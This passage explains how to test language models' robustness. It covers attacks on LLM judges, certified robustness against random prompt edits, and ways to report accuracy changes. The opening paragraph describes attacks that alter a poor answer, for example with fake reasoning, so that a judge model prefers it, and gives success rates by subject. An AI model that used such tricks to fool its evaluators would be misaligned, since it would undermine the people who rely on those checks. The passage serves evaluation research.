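Robustness also varies with subject when a language model judges other models' answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, had judges choose between a good reference answer and a deliberately poor one. The attacks altered the poor answer so that the judge would choose it, for example by adding fake reasoning. The table gives the average success rate for three attacks on four judges.

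| What the judge compared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Summaries of computer code | 74.0% |
| Summaries of news | 69.6% |
| Generated code | 61.7% |
| Code translated into another programming language | 44.9% |
| Translated text | 35.3% |
| Answers on logic, mathematics and general knowledge | 28.3% to 30.9% |

The average across all eight subjects is about 47%, which would understate the risk for summaries and overstate it for mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that a good summary is partly a matter of taste, so a judge has more trouble telling real quality from tricks than when an answer is simply right or wrong. Some of the difference may not come from the attacks, though, because the success rate also counts mistakes a judge would have made anyway. Even within one subject, the rate can vary widely between models. On mathematics, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B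 and 60.0% against Mistral-7B.

The choice of tasks also affects an average. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) wanted to repair and certify models where random changes to a prompt did real harm, so they kept only tasks on which accuracy was at least 70% before the changes and fell by more than 1% after them. This directs effort sensibly, but the remaining tasks are unusually fragile. Across the 24 tasks listed for Llama 3.1 8B, changes to the prompt's format lowered accuracy by an average of 6.4 points, although accuracy rose on eight of them. On the six selected tasks, the average loss was 22.9 points.

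A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model will usually keep the right answer under a stated kind of change. Zhou and colleagues certified an item if

lead of the correct answer over its closest rival ≥ average loss of lead after random edits + an allowance for variation

Under the method's assumptions, the model then gets at least 90% of the item's random variants right. The researchers also adjusted the models to cancel the predictable part of the loss. After this adjustment, the method certified an average of 55.7% of items for Qwen 3 8B under format changes. That average includes 94.3% on choosing a story's title and 2.9% on multiple-choice science questions.

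The certified share for science is low because the method could not guarantee most of the answers, even though Qwen answered 97.8% of the variants of uncertified science questions correctly. A report should therefore give measured accuracy beside the certified share. Neither figure covers an attacker who searches for the worst edit, because these certificates apply only to random changes.

A robustness test should separate results by type of edit as well as by task. Ackerman and colleagues found that rewording lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on BoolQ by 4 points, while surface changes such as typos and capital letters lowered it by 1. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, rewording lowered accuracy by 3 points and surface changes lowered it by 5.

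These losses are also net figures, since some edits repaired wrong answers. The performance drop rate handles repairs badly when researchers calculate it for each item. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a loss of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%, and the rate is undefined if the original answer was wrong and an edit repairs it. Ackerman and colleagues instead used a standard measure called Cohen's h:

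h = 2 arcsin √(score after) − 2 arcsin √(score before)

This gives −1.57 for the fall and +1.57 for the rise. Averaging the absolute value of h shows how much answers moved in either direction. A simpler report could give how many answers each kind of edit broke and how many it repaired.

### Whether separate tests are worth the effort

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. If models become consistent once they master a task, work on accuracy should also improve robustness. They also found that no single kind of prompt change stood out as especially harmful, which suggests that a company may not need a separate test for each. Similarly, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with better average results were also more stable when their style changed.

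This is a good argument for running fewer tests of typos and light rewording on tasks that a system already does very well. It is a much weaker argument for running fewer directional tests, because a high score on ordinary data can hide a missing skill. BERT got 91.1% of ordinary QQP pairs right, yet it failed 98% of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on "before" and "after", which use pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?". If such pairs are rare in the ordinary test data, a model can get them wrong and still score well overall.

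Wording can also matter on tasks that models have not mastered. *DoubtBench* (2026) presented 330 tasks in three forms, and on average the three results were all right or all wrong only 81.3% of the time. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) notes that recent work favours reporting a range of scores across different prompts, which would at least show when a score depends on a lucky choice of words.

For the bicycle company, a small fixed sample of misspelled messages may be enough to check routing. The company should put most of its remaining effort into testing questions that differ by one important word, manual entries for similar models, and messages about danger, where missing a single change could lead to an injury.
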